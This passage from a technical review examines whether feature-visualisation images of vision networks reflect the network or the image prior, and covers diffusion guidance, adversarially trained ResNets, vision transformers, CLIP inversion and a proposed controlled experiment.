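Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with a DINOv3 feature and a text prompt together, and gradually strengthened the prompt. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the content of the images changed substantially, so the feature left much of that content undetermined. They present this as a warning against prompts, but it also applies to their own method, because without a prompt the diffusion model supplies whatever the feature doesn't determine. They accept that a natural-image prior may favour plausible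 pictures and miss evidence that the vision model relies on but that looks unnatural.

### Starting from a single photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes the layout of each synthesised image from one real photograph. The search starts from that photograph instead of noise and changes it to activate the chosen feature more strongly, with a combination of settings that keeps the result close to the original. The averaged photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' work on facets also supplied a starting layout, but that search could move far from it and redraw the subject.

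With this method, one can easily see what the photograph contributed by comparing the image before and after the search. If the search sharpens an ostrich's head and leaves the body alone, the body comes from the photograph. The method is not meant to show that the network could assemble the scene by itself. *Feature Accentuation* also reports that the network processes the altered images along a "natural circuit", meaning roughly the internal path that ordinary photographs take. This addresses the worry that the search raises the activation by some unnatural route, but it doesn't show whether the feature depends on how the parts are arranged.

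*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent related method, which strengthens or weakens one sparse feature in the network's description of a photograph and uses a trained decoder to turn the result back into an image. The decoder has its own biases, as DGN-AM's generator does, but they affect the stronger and weaker versions alike, so comparing the two cancels much of the decoder's contribution.

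The practical gains are modest so far. A language model used different kinds of evidence to predict which of two new photographs would activate a DINOv3 feature more. Adding the edited images to ordinary examples of high and low activation raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8% on a set of bird photographs, but lowered it from 76.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet.

### Controls that would separate the prior from the network

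In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warned that a powerful prior makes it unclear whether a feature in the picture comes from the prior or the network. The obvious test is to keep the prior and change the network so that it no longer responds to whole objects.

One such control would be to scramble the weights within each layer of the classifier and run the same search. A scrambled network has not learned any objects, so if the images still show complete ones, the prior supplied them. Scrambling only the later layers would be more informative, because the network would keep its detectors for edges and textures but lose whatever combined them. The undertrained networks in the DGN-AM experiments were only a partial version of this control, because they had all learned something.

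A local-only network such as BagNet-33 would be a stricter test. If a diffusion prior produced whole peppers as often for BagNet-33 as for ResNet-50, they would be no evidence that ResNet-50 responds to whole objects. With VITAL, the BagNet-33 image should contain about the right number of pepper patches in no particular layout, because none of BagNet-33's features covers a wide enough region to fix their positions. DGN-AM suits this comparison less well because its images get worse as the target network becomes less like CaffeNet. The published tests of these methods don't appear to include either control.

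It would also help to run each method with the network's influence set to zero ($\epsilon_2 = 0$ for the Plug & Play networks and $\beta = 0$ for EnergyDPS). This would show how many objects the prior draws by default and how complete they are.

Finally, researchers can treat the synthesised picture as a hypothesis and test it on real images, where the prior has no influence. Nguyen and colleagues did this with a captioning network. When they searched for an image that would produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", DGN-AM drew branches without birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the captioning network still described a bird. They also synthesised videos for a network that recognises activities, and the frames came out in no sensible order. Shuffling the frames of real videos hardly changed that network's labels, which confirmed that it ignored their order.

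The same approach would work for the arrangement of parts. A researcher could take a coherent pepper from any of these methods, cut it into tiles, rearrange them, and compare ResNet-50's class scores for the original and rearranged images without using a prior. The change in BagNet-33's score on the same two images would estimate how much the seams between tiles lower the score. If ResNet-50's score fell by a much larger proportion than BagNet-33's, that would be evidence that ResNet-50 responds to how the pepper's parts are arranged.

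## What happens when the network changes and the search stays the same

Researchers can also separate the network's contribution from the search's by keeping the search fixed and changing the network. If the searches for two networks start from the same noise and use the same regularisers and number of steps, any difference between the finished images must come from the networks. A generator or set of reference photographs cannot explain why only one image shows a whole pepper.

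However, two networks may produce different images because their gradients differ, even if both have learned the same things about whole objects. The search follows the gradient, so the network determines both which images score highly and which of them the search can reach. Two networks might both score a whole ostrich above scattered heads, while only one has gradients smooth enough to lead the search to it. A regularisation penalty of fixed strength also has less influence on the search when the network's gradients are larger.

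### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training makes a large difference to synthesised images. It trains the network on the hardest version of each photograph that a small change to the pixels can produce. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

where $L_\theta$ is the usual penalty, $-\log P_y$, and $\delta$ is the change to the photograph $x$. The length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of its squared values, can be at most $\varepsilon$.

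In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used $\varepsilon = 3$ for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image 224 pixels wide, a change of this size shifts each colour value by about two levels out of 255, which is too little to notice.

Researchers ran the same search on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ordinary one, maximising the activation of single units in the layer just before the class scores. The search used no penalty, blur or jitter, and started from noise, a plain grey image or a photograph. With the ordinary network, the result often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that people could not interpret. With the adversarially trained network, recognisable features appeared, and each unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting images.

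This comparison is well controlled, but it concerns noise more than repetition. The ordinary network produced few recognisable fragments, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training turns fragments into whole objects. Some of the features Engstrom and colleagues name, such as "stripes" and "red limbs", are parts or surface patterns. Also, each unit in that layer of a ResNet-50 averages a feature over all positions, so extra copies of the feature raise the unit's activation however the network was trained.

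In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), from the same research group, synthesised images of whole classes by raising the log-probability of a class on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They describe the results as "diverse and realistic", and they show random samples rather than selected ones.

But the search did not start from noise. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues shrank the training photographs to a quarter of their width, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them and drew starting images from it. With $n$ photographs $x_i$ and their average $\mu$, this is equivalent to computing

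$$x_0 = \mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,(x_i - \mu)$$

where each $z_i$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Every starting image is therefore a random blend of real photographs of the class, much like the averaged photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' work on facets. The search could also move a distance of at most 40 from its starting image. This is a typical change of about 0.10 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, so much of the original layout could survive.

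The images did well on the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels images confidently and the labels vary. They scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for photographs. They did worse than BigGAN on FID, where lower is better, scoring 36.0 to its 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score overstates the quality of their images, because images optimised for one classifier tend to get confident labels from others. Neither measure counts objects, and neither team reported how often an image contained a whole object or repeated parts.

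Their experiments on filling in missing regions tell us more about arrangement. They replaced a square 60 pixels wide with the photograph's average colour, then raised the score of the correct class while penalising changes outside the square. If the network ignored arrangement, the search might draw a second beak where a wing belongs. The researchers found many of the results remarkably similar to the originals, though some were clearly wrong, and they give no success rate. Continuing the nearby edges and textures would be enough to fill many of these squares.

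### Smoother gradients or better knowledge of objects

Adversarial training acts directly on the gradient. For small changes, the hardest version of a photograph has a penalty of approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L_\theta(x, y) + \varepsilon \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_\theta}{\partial x} \right\rVert_2$$

so training discourages large gradients with respect to the pixels, which are the gradients the search follows. A network that responds strongly to faint speckle will have a high penalty. Once training has reduced this response, the search has to make more visible changes to raise the score. The network then does part of the work of a regulariser, and Engstrom and colleagues themselves describe adversarial training as a prior. *MAGIC* (2022), which synthesises images by inverting a classifier, reports that gradients become more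 structured as $\varepsilon$ increases.

Adversarial training doesn't directly reward the network for using the arrangement of parts. If we replace a patch 32 pixels wide with colour values that differ from the old ones by 0.3, the change has a length of about 17, more than five times the limit of 3. The training therefore never includes images of an ostrich with its head moved to another part of the frame.

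Doshi and colleagues found that adversarial training raises shape bias but hardly changes CSS, even at higher values of $\varepsilon$. Together with the results on gradients, this suggests that adversarial training makes images clearer mainly by changing the gradient. It may also make the network rely on larger or bolder parts, without teaching it how those parts fit together.

The synthesised images and the CSS results come from different studies, so this explanation is uncertain. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, from 76.13% to 57.90% in Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet networks. A network that recognises fewer objects should usually have a lower CSS, so an unchanged score could hide a gain in configural sensitivity. But the gain would have to cancel the loss at several values of $\varepsilon$, which seems unlikely.

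Engstrom and colleagues inverted the adversarially trained network's final feature layer, starting from noise, and obtained images that resembled the original photographs. They also tried to change one photograph until its activations matched those of another. A barely visible change was enough for the ordinary network, while the adversarially trained network required a very large one. These results do not establish that the adversarially trained network has learned whole objects. Shuffling the parts of a photograph is also a very large change in pixel values, so the network could still have similar activations for an intact bird and a shuffled one.

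### Vision transformers

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, visualised features in 38 vision transformers. For feature $i$ in layer $l$, they maximised the sum of its activations over all patches $p$ of the image:

$$\sum_p (f_{l,i})_p$$

Like an averaged class score, this sum rewards extra copies, so repetition in these images could come from the objective alone.

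Ghiasi and colleagues used total variation and jitter in their search, as in earlier work on convolutional networks, and shifted the image by up to 32 pixels. They also added pixel noise that faded during the run, and randomly rescaled and shifted the colour channels at each step. Olah and colleagues, working on a convolutional network, had used rotation, rescaling and smaller shifts, but no random colour changes. If we compared images from the two studies, we couldn't tell whether a difference came from the networks or from these settings.

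The choice of unit matters too. In transformers, the same search gave readable images for units in the wide feed-forward layers, but mostly high-frequency patterns for keys, queries and values, the vectors used to compute attention.

Ghiasi and colleagues report that transformers consistently produced better backgrounds than convolutional networks. They then tested whether transformers also make more use of backgrounds in photographs. With the object masked out, ViT-B/16 had a normalised top-5 accuracy of 31.59%, compared with 18.69% for ResNet-50. The better backgrounds therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the networks, but they don't imply that the object in a synthesised image will be complete.

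There is also reason to expect repetition from transformers. Although every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer, Ghiasi and colleagues found that features stayed local until the last layer. For example, one feature was active on the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard standing there. The last layer then mixed the patches much as average pooling would. A classifier trained on the class token still averaged 75.75% accuracy when applied to single patches, compared with 84.20% on the class token. Görgün and colleagues found repetitive patterns in Fourier and MACO images for both ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-L-32, so switching to a transformer does not by itself prevent repetition.

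For one feature in a CLIP transformer, the search produced an image of a crowd of people. The photographs that activated the feature most contained repeated objects of different kinds, so the feature apparently responds to repetition itself, and a crowded image represents it accurately. This also suggests that training on captions can teach a network to distinguish one object from many. Such a network could learn to score a single lighthouse higher than a row of them, although one feature isn't enough to show that it does.

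### Inverting CLIP

In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues started from noise and searched for images that match a text prompt according to CLIP. The results often combined several requested elements in one scene, such as a panda dressed as a scientist and mixing chemicals. The researchers judged these images much better than earlier ones from classifiers and suggested that CLIP's larger training set might be the reason.

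However, the search had also changed. It enlarged the image in stages, from 64 to 128 and then 224 pixels. At every step it rotated the image by up to 30 degrees, shifted it by up to 10%, rescaled it and altered its colours. It also ran for 3,400 steps, compared with 400 in Ghiasi and colleagues' work on transformers, and maximised cosine similarity instead of a class score. Any of these differences could have improved the images.

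A fairer comparison in the same paper used three CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 design. One was trained on 400 million captioned images, and the others on 15 million and 12 million. The two models trained on less data produced poor images. This supports Kazemi and colleagues' explanation, although the datasets may also differ in quality. The published evidence is a small set of pictures, and the researchers did not count complete objects or repeated parts.

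An image can also contain recognisable objects in the wrong relationship. For the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the search produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. CLIP may respond to the arrangement of a kitten's parts but not to which animal is bigger. Or the text network's vector for the prompt may not record which adjective belongs to which animal.

### An experiment with matched networks

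*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) also applies one visualiser to several networks, using Ghiasi and colleagues' method on randomly chosen units in large pretrained models. It includes a ViT-B/16 with random weights to check that the patterns in the images come from learning. The comparison is meant to show that models and layers represent different things, and it doesn't measure whether the images show whole objects.

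To test the two explanations for repeated fragments, a study would need networks that are similar in accuracy but differ in CSS. A brief literature search found no study that visualises such networks with one method and counts the objects, though one may exist. It could work as follows:

1. Compare the label-trained ViT-B/16 with SigLIP's ViT-B/16, which has similar ImageNet accuracy and a much higher CSS. SigLIP has no class units, so train a new linear classifier on each network's final features, using the same photographs, and measure accuracy and CSS again. The label-trained ViT-B/16 models with different position encodings would be a useful second set, provided that their accuracies are close.
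2. Run the same search on each network from the same noise, with total variation and jitter but no learned prior, centring or staged enlargement. Use steps of fixed length, so that larger gradients don't produce larger steps, and try several penalty strengths.
3. Choose classes that usually appear as single objects, such as "beacon", along with the nine animals from the CSS test. Use many classes instead of many runs per class, because runs from different noise often give similar images.
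4. Use the blind count suggested earlier for comparing methods, with raters recording complete objects, incomplete objects and loose parts.

Blind ratings of this kind are practical. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used them to compare how interpretable single units and sparse autoencoder features are. It also annotated about 6,600 features across a standard vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2.

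The possible causes of repeated fragments lead to different predictions:

| Main cause | High-CSS network | Low-CSS network | After adding a bias towards the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The low-CSS network has learned only parts | Mostly complete objects | Mostly loose parts | Fewer parts from the low-CSS network, but still few complete objects |
| The search fails to assemble objects | Mostly loose parts | Mostly loose parts | More complete objects from both |
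| The score adds up evidence over positions | Several complete objects | Many loose parts | Fewer copies from both |

The causes could also act together. For example, if SigLIP produced repeated whole ostriches and the label-trained network produced detached heads, that would support both the first and third causes.

Even if the high-CSS network produced more complete objects, the reason might be that its gradients are easier to follow. To check this, researchers could start the search on the low-CSS network from a complete ostrich produced with the other network. If the search kept the ostrich whole and reached a higher score than it had from noise, the original search must have missed a better image. If the search broke the ostrich into parts while raising the score, that would be evidence for the local-parts view.

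An adversarially trained BagNet-33 would help to isolate the effect of smoother gradients, because its gradients would change but it still could not use the wider arrangement of parts. If its images improved as much as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, ResNet-50's improvement would not be evidence that it had learned how the parts of an object fit together.
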